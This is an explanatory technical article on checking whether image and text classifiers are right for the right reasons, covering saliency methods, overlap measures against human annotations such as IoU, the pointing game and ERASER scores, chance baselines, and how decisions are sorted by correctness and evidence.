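# Scoring whether a model is right for the right reasons: comparing its evidence with human annotations, sorting its decisions, and the limits of doing so at scale

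## What does it mean for a model to be right for the right reasons?

A machine-learning model is right for the right reasons when its answer is correct and the evidence it used is relevant to the question. MIT News' *Does this artificial intelligence think like a human?* gives the example of a model that fails the second condition because it correctly calls a skin lesion cancerous based on an unrelated blip in the clinical photograph. To catch such cases, researchers use a saliency method to estimate which parts of the input mattered to the model, then compare them with the parts a person marked as relevant.

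The best-known example comes from *Why Should I Trust You?* by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), which introduced the saliency method LIME. To build a bad classifier on purpose, they trained a simple model to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen by hand so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the model predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour or pose.

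They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had each taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. Eight predictions were correct, and the two errors were on a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they would trust the model in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They answered the same questions again after seeing the same photographs with LIME's highlights.

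| | Before the highlights | After the highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Nearly half the students had thought of snow before seeing the highlights, though all of them had other guesses too. The highlights mostly added certainty. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that the sample is small, and they describe no comparison group that looked at the photographs twice without highlights, so a second look may account for some of the change. Two of the ten pictures also broke the pattern, which gave the students a clue that a developer would often lack. If every wolf had been in snow and every husky out of it, the classifier would have labeled all ten pictures correctly.

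Later accounts sometimes omit that the flaw was deliberate. *The Pitfalls of Benchmarking in Algorithm Selection* (2025), for instance, says explanation tools found the snow in a "Husky vs. Wolf" dataset. Because the flaw was deliberate, the experiment is good evidence that people can spot a planted flaw from highlights, but much weaker evidence that highlights will expose a flaw nobody planted.

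### Why test accuracy misses a shortcut

A classifier gives each possible label a score. The softmax function then turns these scores into positive shares that add up to one. If label $c$ has score $s_c$, its share is $p_c = e^{s_c} / \sum_k e^{s_k}$. The label with the largest share is the prediction. For one photograph in the LIME paper, Google's Inception network gave 0.32 to "electric guitar", 0.24 to "acoustic guitar" and 0.21 to "Labrador". These numbers don't show which pixels led to them. Accuracy gives even less detail, since it measures only how often the predicted label is correct.

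Developers normally measure accuracy on examples randomly held out from the data they collected. This guards against memorisation, but any coincidence found throughout the training examples will also appear in the test examples. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) calls a rule that exploits such a coincidence a shortcut. A shortcut does well on data like the training data and fails when conditions change.

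In a toy example, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using images in which stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve that task: go by shape, count the white pixels (the moons are smaller), or go by position. All three give the same answers on any test set with the same arrangement, so accuracy on such a set can't distinguish them, however large the set is. The network had learned position, and it did no better than guessing once the shapes were moved around.

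The same problem occurs in real data. Geirhos and colleagues cite a model that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, partly from a metal token visible on the scan, and could predict the diagnosis fairly well from that hospital's pneumonia rate.

Choosing a model by its accuracy can even lead to the wrong choice. Ribeiro and colleagues trained two text classifiers to separate messages about atheism from messages about Christianity. One learned from the original newsgroup posts and the other from a version with many of the accidental cues removed. For example, the word "Posting" in the message headers appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. They then tested both classifiers on web pages about the same two subjects.

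| Training data | Accuracy on held-out newsgroup posts | Accuracy on new web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original posts | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned posts | 88.6% | 69.0% |

A developer who went by the first column would have deployed the worse classifier.

Newer and much larger models still have this problem. *Chimera* (2025) used diagrams to test 15 open vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Some scored about as well when given only the question and answer options. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) removed the images from a spatial-reasoning test for three more recent models, and found that many of the scores that held up came from models repeating the same answer, which happened to match a frequent label. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) catalogues 124 misleading correlations from real-world images. One of them leads a model to conclude that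 a person walking with ski poles is skiing.

Removing the image can show that a model did not need it, but not which part of the image mattered when it was present. An auditor needs a saliency method to determine that, for example to check whether the model relied on the ski poles in the picture.

### How saliency methods compute importance

A saliency method scores each part of an input by its importance to the model's output. Four such methods recur in studies that compare a model's evidence with a person's.

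*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) uses plain gradients to measure how important each pixel is to a label's score. It takes the derivative of the score with respect to each pixel, which is the rate at which the score would change if that pixel changed very slightly, and uses the size of the derivative as the pixel's importance. A single backward pass through the network gives the importance of every pixel.

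**Integrated Gradients.** Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, start from a neutral baseline, such as a black image, move in a straight line to the real input, and accumulate the gradients along the way. For a model $F$, input $x$ and baseline $x'$, the importance of feature $i$ is

$$(x_i - x'_i) \times \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha (x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha .$$

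These numbers add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, the whole change in output between the baseline and the input.

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) builds a heatmap from the last convolutional layer of an image network. This layer holds a set of small grids, each recording where in the image some learned pattern occurs. The method weights each grid by the average gradient of the label's score with respect to it, adds the weighted grids and keeps only the positive values. It then stretches the resulting coarse heatmap, which is 14 by 14 cells for the networks described in the paper, over the image.

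LIME, by Ribeiro and colleagues, uses only the model's inputs and outputs. It divides a photograph into patches of similar pixels, greys out random selections of them, and records the model's output for each altered copy. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the results, with copies closer to the original counting for more. A patch's weight in that sum is its importance. For text, LIME removes words instead of patches.

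These are answers to different questions, and they may disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues show how plain gradients can mislead with the function $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so plain gradients give $x$ no importance, although the output depends only on $x$. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of 0 gives $x$ an importance of 1, but that result depends on the baseline, which someone has to choose. LIME has a different limitation. If a model labels every sepia-toned photograph "retro", no set of patches can express the reason, because the tint covers the whole image.

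Saliency methods have also revealed flaws that nobody planted. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses on 250 images of each from a popular image search engine. It did well on other images from the search engine but reached only 82% at test time. Grad-CAM's heatmaps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and when the researchers checked the training images, they found that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. They added female doctors and male nurses while keeping the number of images per class the same. The retrained network reached 90% on a more balanced test set. This is better evidence than the husky example for the practical value of highlights, because the heatmaps led to a checkable fact about the data and then to a fix.

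### What people mark, and what "alignment" means here

A ground truth annotation marks the parts of the input that people consider relevant to the correct answer. *Shared Interest* (Boggust, Hoover and colleagues, 2021), a method for comparing a model's evidence with these annotations across a whole dataset, uses several kinds: a rectangle around the object in everyday photographs, an outline of the lesion in skin images, and the sentences about one aspect of the beer, such as its aroma, in beer reviews. Annotations in other studies can be as fine as single words. For example, four annotators selected the spans of text they considered relevant to the task for *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026), which examines how removing parts of a language model affects its explanations.

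Boggust and colleagues describe the annotation as the features important to a human's decision. That is a fair description of a sentence marked in a review, but applying it to a rectangle drawn around a dog requires a further assumption. The rectangle records where the dog is, and nobody asked the person who drew it how they knew it was a dog.

They call the agreement between the two sets of features "alignment", and sort each decision into one of eight categories according to that agreement and whether the answer was correct. Alignment here means only that the model's evidence and a person's evidence lie in the same place, so a lesion classifier with no goals can be perfectly aligned. In AI safety, the word usually means that a system's goals agree with what people want.

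A human's reason is also not always the one to aim for. Geirhos and colleagues point out that in medicine people may want a model that improves on human judgement, and such a model might rely on something real that doctors overlook. "The right reasons" can therefore mean evidence that a person would cite or evidence that will still predict the answer where the model is used. The two usually coincide, but overlap with human annotations relates to the first, while shortcuts do harm because the evidence they rely on stops predicting the answer.

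### Plausibility and faithfulness

So far we have assumed that the highlights show what the model used. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two qualities of an explanation that people easily confuse. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to humans, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that led to the model's output. Researchers usually measure plausibility as agreement with the reasons people would have given, which is slightly narrower than being convincing.

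An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. Suppose a developer adds a component that writes a one-sentence justification for each of a classifier's decisions, and trains it on justifications that people wrote. The component will learn to produce sentences that sound like good human reasons, but nothing in that training ties them to what happened inside the classifier. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with such an explanation, and takes it for the model's real reasoning. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there. That seems right, since an implausible one would at least have put the judge on guard.

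Highlights can fail in the same way. The pointing game is a yes-or-no test of whether the most important point lies within the human marks. Wang and Wang (2022) observe in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* that an edge detector would do well on this test, even though it just traces outlines in a photograph and has no connection to the model.

They also built the opposite case, using a simple linear model that recognises handwritten digits, where each pixel's contribution to a score is known exactly. They altered the model so that the top left corner contributed most to every digit's score. This raised all ten scores by the same amount, so the predictions did not change and accuracy stayed at 79.51%. The pointing-game score fell from 100% to 0%, even though the highlights were faithful both times. However, a pixel that adds equally to every digit's score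 does not affect whether the model chooses a 7 over a 1, and a person looking for the model's reasons would want to know about that choice.

Overlap with human marks measures plausibility directly, but it supports a claim about the model's reasons only if the highlights are faithful. High overlap may mean that the model relied on the lesion, or that the saliency method tends to highlight conspicuous objects whatever the model does. If overlap is low, the model may have relied on the background, or the method may have failed to highlight what the model used. Sundararajan and colleagues faced this problem when evaluating their own method, because every empirical test they could think of failed to distinguish a misbehaving model from a misbehaving saliency method.

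Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people should not be asked to judge whether highlights are faithful, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Correct labels do not help either, because they reflect what the model should have done. Tests of faithfulness therefore work on the model itself, for example by deleting the highlighted words and checking whether the output changes. Such tests are indirect, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls faithfulness an open validation problem, since different tests rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no method to be faithful on every input, and prefer to ask whether a method is faithful enough for a given model, task or kind of input.

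An explanation can mislead readers even when it is guaranteed to be faithful. In some text classifiers, a first stage selects a few words and a second stage receives only those words, so the highlighted words make up the second stage's entire input. But Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, point out that the first stage could choose the label itself and encode it in its selection, for instance by picking words near the beginning for one label and near the end for the other. To test whether this was possible, they trained a separate classifier on only the positions of the selected words. For one such system, it recovered the decisions on film reviews 69% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. As they acknowledge, this does not prove that the second stage used the positions, but a reader who sees sensible words highlighted cannot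 assume that the system relied on their meaning.

### One decision and the whole model

Each set of highlights is a local explanation, which covers the model's decision on a single photograph and, in LIME's case, its behaviour on altered copies of that photograph. A global explanation describes how the model behaves across all the inputs it may receive. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that a local explanation does not provide a global one, because a feature that matters a great deal overall may play no part in a particular decision, and vice versa.

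The husky experiment involved both. The students saw local highlights on ten photographs. The claim that the classifier relies on snow is global, and the researchers could make it because they had arranged the training photographs themselves and checked the predictions on 60 more. The students had to infer the rule from their ten. Most succeeded, partly because the rule was simple and applied nearly everywhere. It would have been harder to infer if the model had used snow for only one photograph in fifty.

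Nobody can look at the heatmaps for thousands of decisions, so it matters which ones people choose. Ribeiro and colleagues wrote a procedure that picks a handful of decisions whose explanations together cover the features that matter most often. In their comparison of the two newsgroup classifiers, people who saw these decisions were much better than people who saw a random selection at identifying the classifier that would perform well on new data. Boggust and colleagues object that in practice analysts often inspect a few ad hoc or cherry-picked examples. They propose replacing visual inspection with scores for how much the highlights overlap with human marks. A program can compute these scores for every annotated input and then sort the inputs by score.

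## How is the overlap between a model's evidence and a human's measured?

Once a saliency method has highlighted some parts of an input and a person has marked others, comparing them is a matter of counting. Let $S$ be the highlights, $G$ the ground truth annotation, and $|\cdot|$ the number of pixels, patches or words in a set. Boggust and colleagues use three ratios, each between 0 and 1:

$$\text{GTC} = \frac{|G \cap S|}{|G|}, \qquad \text{SC} = \frac{|G \cap S|}{|S|}, \qquad \text{IoU} = \frac{|G \cap S|}{|G \cup S|} .$$

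Ground truth coverage (GTC), or recall, is the share of the human marks that the highlights include. Saliency coverage (SC), or precision, is the share of the highlights that lie within the marks. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the overlap by everything that either set contains, so it falls when either set includes something the other doesn't.

For example, a person marks 40 cells of an image divided into 100, the saliency method highlights 30, and 24 cells are in both sets. GTC is 24/40 = 0.60 and SC is 24/30 = 0.80. Together the sets cover 40 + 30 − 24 = 46 cells, so IoU is 24/46 = 0.52.

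The same subtraction links the three measures. Since $|G \cup S| = |G| + |S| - |G \cap S|$, dividing both sides by $|G \cap S|$ gives

$$\frac{1}{\text{IoU}} = \frac{1}{\text{GTC}} + \frac{1}{\text{SC}} - 1$$

whenever the sets overlap at all. In the example, 1.67 + 1.25 − 1 = 1.92, and 1/1.92 is 0.52 again. The three measures therefore carry only two independent pieces of information, and IoU can never exceed the smaller of the other two.

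IoU also doesn't show which way the two sets differ. It is 0.5 if the highlights cover 20 of the 40 marked cells and nothing else, and also 0.5 if they cover all 40 marked cells and 40 cells of background. An auditor looking for shortcuts would worry much more about the background, which only SC reveals (it is 1.0 in the first case and 0.5 in the second).

### From importance numbers to highlights

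These ratios require a set of pixels or words, but most saliency methods score every one, so someone has to choose which to include. Boggust and colleagues use a different rule for each kind of material. With plain gradients, they keep every pixel whose importance is more than one standard deviation above the mean for that image. With LIME, they keep the five patches that most support the prediction. For beer reviews scored with Integrated Gradients, they add words in order of importance until the model makes its original prediction with 85% confidence from those words alone. They also use Sufficient Input Subsets, a method that looks for a minimal set of words that passes this kind of test.

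The choice matters a good deal. Suppose that in the 100-cell image the ten most important cells all lie within the marks, and that the proportion falls as the cut becomes more lenient:

| Cells kept | Cells shared with the marks | GTC | SC | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 30 | 24 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| 60 | 36 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 40 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

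Every row uses the same model, image and importance numbers. Boggust and colleagues found the same trade-off on real photographs of vehicles, where stricter cuts raised SC and lowered GTC and IoU. Changing the cut can also move a decision into another alignment category.

Keeping a fixed number of parts causes a further problem when the marked regions vary in size. If the rule keeps 30 cells and the person marked 60, GTC cannot exceed 0.5 however good the model is. If the person marked 10, SC cannot exceed 0.33. Differences in object size then look like differences in alignment. Boggust and colleagues accept fixed sizes when the marked regions are all about the same size, as in standardised medical images, and otherwise prefer a cutoff based on the importance values or the model's behaviour.

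The shape of the highlights also affects the score. Plain gradients tend to produce scattered pixels, while Grad-CAM produces connected regions, which Boggust and colleagues found often score higher. They advise comparing scores only when the saliency method and cut-off rule are the same. If one model averages an IoU of 0.5 with Grad-CAM and another averages 0.3 with plain gradients, the difference is not evidence that the first model is better aligned.

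Many saliency methods give each pixel of a colour image a separate number for each of the three colour channels, and these numbers must be merged into one before the cut. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) tried ten ways of merging them and reported the best-scoring way for each saliency method and measure. That is reasonable for comparing saliency methods, where each should appear at its best, but it would bias the scores upwards in an audit of a model.

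### Measures that need no cut-off

The pointing game avoids the cut by using only the highest point of the heatmap. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016) introduced it in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* to test how well saliency methods locate objects in crowded photographs. For each kind of object in a photograph, they computed a heatmap and recorded a hit if its highest point lay on an object of that kind, and a miss otherwise. The score is the proportion of hits for each kind of object, averaged over the kinds. Points within 15 pixels of a marked object also counted as hits, because one of the methods produced maps only seven cells across. *There and Back Again* (2020) uses the same margin.

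Some saliency methods mark each pixel as either important or unimportant, so their maps have no highest point. To get one, *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019) computes masks of four different sizes, adds them together and blurs the sum. The point used in the pointing game therefore depends partly on the blurring.

Zhang and colleagues wanted to compare saliency methods, so they supplied the correct label and ignored whether the classifier would have chosen it. An auditor, who wants to learn about the classifier, may interpret the same score differently. *Ablation Path Saliency* (2022) points out that misses may be the most informative cases, because they can indicate that the classifier is using the background.

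One highest point is very little to go on, and other measures use all the importance numbers. The CLEVR-XAI benchmark consists of questions about computer-generated scenes of simple objects, for which a program works out the relevant objects. It scores a heatmap by the share of total importance that falls inside the marks. If $r_i$ is the importance of pixel $i$, with no negative values, then

$$\text{mass accuracy} = \frac{\sum_{i \in G} r_i}{\sum_i r_i} .$$

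Mass accuracy is SC with each pixel weighted by its importance. Suppose that in the 100-cell image the 24 shared cells have an importance of 3 each, the six highlighted cells outside the marks have 1 each, and the rest have none. The mass accuracy is then 72/78 = 0.92, higher than the SC of 0.80 because the six cells outside the marks have less weight than the shared ones.

The benchmark's other measure, rank accuracy, keeps as many top pixels as there are marked pixels and reports the share of those top pixels that lie within the marks. $S$ and $G$ are then the same size, so GTC and SC are equal and one number is enough. The measure still needs a cutoff, but the annotation sets it.

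The area under the precision-recall curve, or AUPRC, uses every possible cut. The curve plots SC against GTC as the cut moves from the strictest to the most lenient. The four rows of the table above would be four points on this curve. The area is 1 if every marked part ranks above every unmarked part. Only the order of the parts matters, so a faint stray highlight and a bright one count the same if they have the same rank.

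Some saliency methods also give negative numbers to parts of the input that count against a label. Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, use these numbers too. They arrange four photographs in a two-by-two mosaic, two of them showing the class of interest, and treat those two as the marked region. Positive importance there is correct and negative importance is an error, while the reverse holds for the other two photographs. This lets them calculate precision, recall and other standard classifier measures. Only four of the methods they examined return negative numbers, so the others get just a precision score.

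Their recall, unlike GTC, is the share of the importance on the two relevant photographs that is positive rather than negative. A method that highlighted one corner of one of these photographs, and gave no negative importance to either, would have perfect recall but a tiny GTC.

### Words, phrases and the ERASER benchmark

Much of the standard practice for text comes from *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven datasets in which people marked rationales, the snippets of text that support the correct label. The datasets include clinical trial reports, film reviews and factual claims to check against a source.

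Token F1 combines SC and GTC at the level of tokens, which are words or pieces of words:

$$\text{F1} = \frac{2 \times \text{SC} \times \text{GTC}}{\text{SC} + \text{GTC}} .$$

F1 is 0.69 in the 100-cell example. For a single decision, it adds no information beyond IoU, because IoU = F1 / (2 − F1). The two therefore always rank decisions in the same order.

IoU F1 works with whole phrases. A highlighted phrase counts as a match if its IoU with some human-marked phrase is above 0.5, and the F1 formula is then applied to matched phrases instead of matched tokens. Suppose a person marks a phrase of ten words and another of four. The model highlights three phrases:

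- nine words, eight of them inside the ten-word phrase (IoU 8/11 = 0.73, a match)
- four words, two of them inside the four-word phrase (IoU 2/6 = 0.33, no match)
- three words somewhere else (no match)

One of the three highlighted phrases matches one of the two marked phrases, so IoU F1 is 0.40. Ten of the 16 highlighted words are among the 14 marked ones, so token F1 is 0.67.

The gap can be much larger in practice. DeYoung and colleagues tested a system on film reviews that selects words and then classifies the review from those words alone. When trained without human rationales, it had a token F1 of 0.322 and an IoU F1 of 0.012. Selecting scattered single words would produce this pattern, since each word can fall inside a marked phrase without covering half of it. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) softens the all-or-nothing rule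 by scoring each phrase by its highest IoU with any phrase from the other source, then averaging the scores. It also repeats the calculation for 19 numbers of selected tokens, so the result depends less on any single cutoff.

Recall is hard to interpret when annotators marked only some of the evidence. If a reviewer praises a film in five sentences and the annotator marks two of them, a model that relies on the other three would score zero on every overlap measure. DeYoung and colleagues therefore collected exhaustive marks for at least part of several test sets, and they describe recall as a noisy measure where the marks are not exhaustive.

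All of these scores measure plausibility. DeYoung and colleagues add two measures of faithfulness that leave the human marks out entirely. Let $m(x)_j$ be the probability that the model gives to its predicted label $j$ for the text $x$, and let $r$ be the highlighted words. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j .$$

Comprehensiveness is the fall in probability when the highlighted words are deleted, so a high value is good. Sufficiency is the fall when the model sees only the highlighted words, so a low value is good, despite the name. For saliency methods that score every word, DeYoung and colleagues repeat both tests with the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens and average the results.

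Suppose a model gives a review a probability of 0.90 of being positive, and a saliency method highlights some of the review's words. Deleting those words lowers the probability to 0.30, and the words alone give 0.85. Comprehensiveness is 0.60 and sufficiency 0.05, so these words had a large effect. Suppose another saliency method highlights exactly the words a person marked. Deleting them lowers the probability only to 0.88, and on their own they give 0.50. Token F1 is a perfect 1.0, but comprehensiveness is 0.02 and sufficiency 0.40. Averaging agreement and faithfulness into one score would hide this gap between them.

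DeYoung and colleagues found a milder version of the same conflict on real film reviews. They measured how important words were to one classifier in several ways, one of which used attention, the weights by which the network combines information from different words.

| Source of the importance numbers | AUPRC (agreement with people) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
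|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradients | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random numbers | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

Attention agrees best with people, while LIME does best on both tests of faithfulness but agrees with people barely more than random numbers do. An auditor who picked the saliency method with the highest overlap would have picked attention and got a less faithful picture of the classifier. This is why the benchmark reports the two kinds of measure separately, without favouring any one of them. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* also reports them separately, but then combines them into an overall score. It adds token F1, IoU F1 and comprehensiveness and subtracts sufficiency, so good agreement can make up for poor faithfulness.

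### What chance alone would score

Whether an SC of 0.80 is high depends on what random highlights would score. If 30 of the 100 cells are highlighted at random, each highlighted cell has a 40% chance of being one of the 40 marked cells, so on average 12 will be. The expected SC is then 12/30 = 0.40, the expected GTC is 12/40 = 0.30, and the IoU is about 12/58 = 0.21. A single random point hits the marks 40% of the time, which is the chance score in the pointing game.

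The expected SC of random highlights is the share of the image that the person marked, and their expected GTC is the share that the method highlighted. Large marked regions therefore inflate SC and pointing game scores. If the person had drawn a rectangle covering 80 cells, random highlights would have an expected SC of 0.80, and the score in our example would mean nothing.

Widening the marks can only raise SC. The CLEVR-XAI benchmark has both narrow and wide marks for the same question. For "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", the narrow marks cover the sphere and the wide ones cover every object in the scene. A model that relied on the wrong object would fail against the narrow marks but pass against the wide ones. The benchmark uses the wide marks only as a weak check that the importance falls on objects rather than the background.

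Low thresholds also inflate overlap scores. *From slides (through tiles) to pixels* (2023), a paper on explaining models that analyze pathology slides, calculates the expected overlap between two maps of random numbers between 0 and 1, both cut at a threshold $t$. The precision is $1 - t$ and the IoU is $(1-t)/(1+t)$. At a threshold of 0.5 these are 0.50 and 0.33, and at 0.1 they rise to 0.90 and 0.82.

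Random highlights are also too easy to beat, because people tend to put the subject in the middle of a photograph. Zhang and colleagues included a baseline that uses no model and always points at the centre of the image. Here are its results next to those of two saliency methods, plain gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network layer by layer. Both were applied to the same small network. The difficult photographs are those where the marked objects fill less than a quarter of the image and another kind of object is present.

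| Share of hits | Centre of the image | Plain gradients | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC07, all photographs | 69.5% | 78.6% | 68.1% |
| PASCAL VOC07, difficult photographs | 42.6% | 59.8% | 41.3% |
| COCO, all photographs | 27.7% | 38.7% | 32.5% |

On PASCAL VOC07, LRP scores 68%, slightly below a baseline that always picks the centre of the image. On COCO, a score of 38.7% is 11 points above the same baseline. Without the baseline, the VOC07 score would look respectable and the COCO score poor.

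Boxes drawn around whole objects show the same effect. *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (2017) measured how often a box derived from the highlights fails to match the annotated one. The error was 41.7% for plain gradients, 46.3% for a fixed box in the centre, and 59.7% for a box around the entire image, which was therefore right about 40% of the time. *How close are we to understanding image-based saliency?* (2014) reaches a similar conclusion about models that predict where people look in a picture, and argues for comparing them with a bias towards the centre rather than a uniform distribution.

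In text, random numbers sometimes match human annotations better than saliency methods do. On the fact-checking dataset in ERASER, DeYoung and colleagues report an AUPRC of 0.244 for random numbers, 0.235 for attention and 0.232 for gradients. On a set of common-sense questions, random numbers score 0.594 and LIME 0.544. These questions average only 28 tokens, and people presumably marked a large part of each, which would raise the random score. LIME scored only 0.280 on film reviews, but that was slightly better than chance, so its higher score on the questions doesn't show that it agreed with people better there.

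An overlap score therefore needs a null baseline, the score highlights would get if they were unrelated to the decision. A simple correction subtracts this chance score and divides by the gap between chance and a perfect score. For the SC in our example, this gives (0.80 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.67. A stricter baseline pairs each image's highlights with the marks from a different image, which preserves the sizes of both sets and their tendency towards the centre and removes only the link between them. Even this baseline would not rule out highlights produced by an edge detector.

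### Highlights for which label?

A saliency method explains the score of one label, which someone has to choose. Boggust and colleagues normally use the label the model predicted, while the pointing game uses the labels of the objects actually in the image. The choice matters only when the model is wrong, because the highlights for the predicted and true labels can then cover different parts of the image. If a model calls a husky a wolf, the highlights for "wolf" may cover the snow, which would suggest why the model went wrong. The highlights for "husky" may cover the dog's face, which would suggest that the model found some of the right evidence but other evidence outweighed it. An audit of errors that used only the true label could miss the snow.

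In one demonstration, Boggust and colleagues took a photograph of an otterhound with a person, computed highlights for each of a model's 1,000 labels, and looked for the labels whose highlights best matched a region chosen by the user. When the user selected the person's hat, the best matches were "sombrero", "cowboy hat" and "bonnet". Overlap with the hat gives little information about why the model would label the photograph "otterhound".

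Which evidence is relevant also depends on the labels being contrasted. In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2025) distinguish a pointwise explanation ("Why husky?") from a contrastive one ("Why husky and not shih-tzu?"). They also separate explanations of a single class from those of a group of classes ("Why dog?"). Fur texture may help to tell a husky from a shih-tzu but be irrelevant to telling a dog from a cat. They note that most measures, including the pointing game and overlap with boxes, assume a pointwise explanation.

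An outline of the whole dog is a poor standard for a contrastive explanation. If a husky and a shih-tzu differ mainly in the face and coat, good contrastive highlights will leave out much of the dog and get a low GTC. The annotator would have to mark what distinguishes the two breeds instead of drawing a box around the dog.

Zhang and colleagues measured the effect directly. They used the same network to make heatmaps for a label such as "elephant" and contrastive heatmaps, which subtract a map for "non-elephant".

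| | Ordinary heatmaps | Contrastive heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing game, PASCAL VOC07 (higher is better) | 79.3% | 85.1% |
| Pointing game, difficult photographs (higher is better) | 60.4% | 72.3% |
| Error in boxing the main object, ImageNet (lower is better) | 38.7% | 57.0% |

The contrastive maps point at the right object more often but are much worse at covering it. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the fact that these maps tend to highlight only the most distinctive part of an object. Which kind of heatmap is better therefore depends on the measure, and a low IoU for a contrastive map does not by itself suggest that the model used the wrong evidence.

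An auditor may also choose a contrast without noticing, by explaining a label's softmax share instead of its raw score. The gradient of the share $p_c$ with respect to a pixel $x_i$ is

$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial x_i} = p_c \left( \frac{\partial s_c}{\partial x_i} - \sum_k p_k \frac{\partial s_k}{\partial x_i} \right),$$

which compares the pixel's effect on the label's own score with its average effect on all the scores. A pixel that raises every score equally has a gradient of zero here. In the altered digit classifier from the previous section, the top left corner would therefore dominate the highlights for a raw score and disappear from the highlights for a share.

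*Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (Brinner and Zarrieß, 2025) builds this choice into its method, which searches for a mask that keeps the evidence for a label and hides the rest. If the search maximises the label's share, the mask keeps only evidence specific to that label. If it maximises the label's own score alone, the mask also keeps evidence that the label has in common with other labels. For a photograph of a husky, the first mask could highlight the markings on its face and the second the whole dog. This could change GTC greatly even though the model is the same.

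## How is each decision sorted into a category?

An overlap score describes the evidence and leaves out whether the answer was correct. The simplest way to combine the two is a table with four cells, shown here with the husky and wolf classifier:

| | Evidence right | Evidence wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer right | The highlights cover a husky's face, and the model answers "husky" | The highlights cover the snow around a wolf, and the model answers "wolf" |
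| Answer wrong | The highlights cover a husky's face, and the model answers "wolf" | The highlights cover the snow around a husky, and the model answers "wolf" |

Every decision in the top row counts as correct when accuracy is calculated. Correct decisions that rely on shortcuts fall in the top right cell, and they can't be detected from the answer alone.

It is usually easy to tell whether the answer is right, although a model that outputs a number needs a margin of error. For beer reviews scored from 0 to 1, Boggust and colleagues accept any prediction within 0.05 of the true score. Judging whether the evidence is right requires more choices, and researchers have used quite different rules. They also disagree about whether the bottom left cell can contain any decisions.

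### Can a wrong answer have the right evidence?

Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, leave that cell empty. Their method, CAIPI, builds on active learning, in which a program picks the examples that should teach a model the most and asks a person to label them. CAIPI also shows the person the model's own prediction and a LIME explanation of it. What the person does next depends on which of three cases applies:

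- If the prediction and the explanation are both right, the person does nothing.
- If the prediction is wrong, the person supplies the correct label and ignores the explanation.
- If the prediction is right but the explanation is wrong, the person marks the words or patches that the explanation wrongly treats as relevant. CAIPI then makes copies of the example in which those parts are altered but the label is the same, and trains the model on them so that it learns not to depend on those parts.

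Teso and Kersting call the explanation of a wrong prediction "necessarily wrong". This is true if an explanation is an argument for a label, since there is no good argument for a wrong label, but not if it only shows where the evidence lies, because a model can rely on a husky's face and still answer "wolf". *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (2020), which presents a later version of the scheme, concedes that such an explanation may give some signal about why the prediction was wrong, but still treats it as simply wrong. Leaving the category for wrong predictions with right reasons empty is therefore a convention that saves the person some work.

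Their corrections also cover only irrelevant parts that the explanation included, since the person doesn't mark relevant parts that it left out. In the previous section's terms, only low SC counts as a fault, not low GTC.

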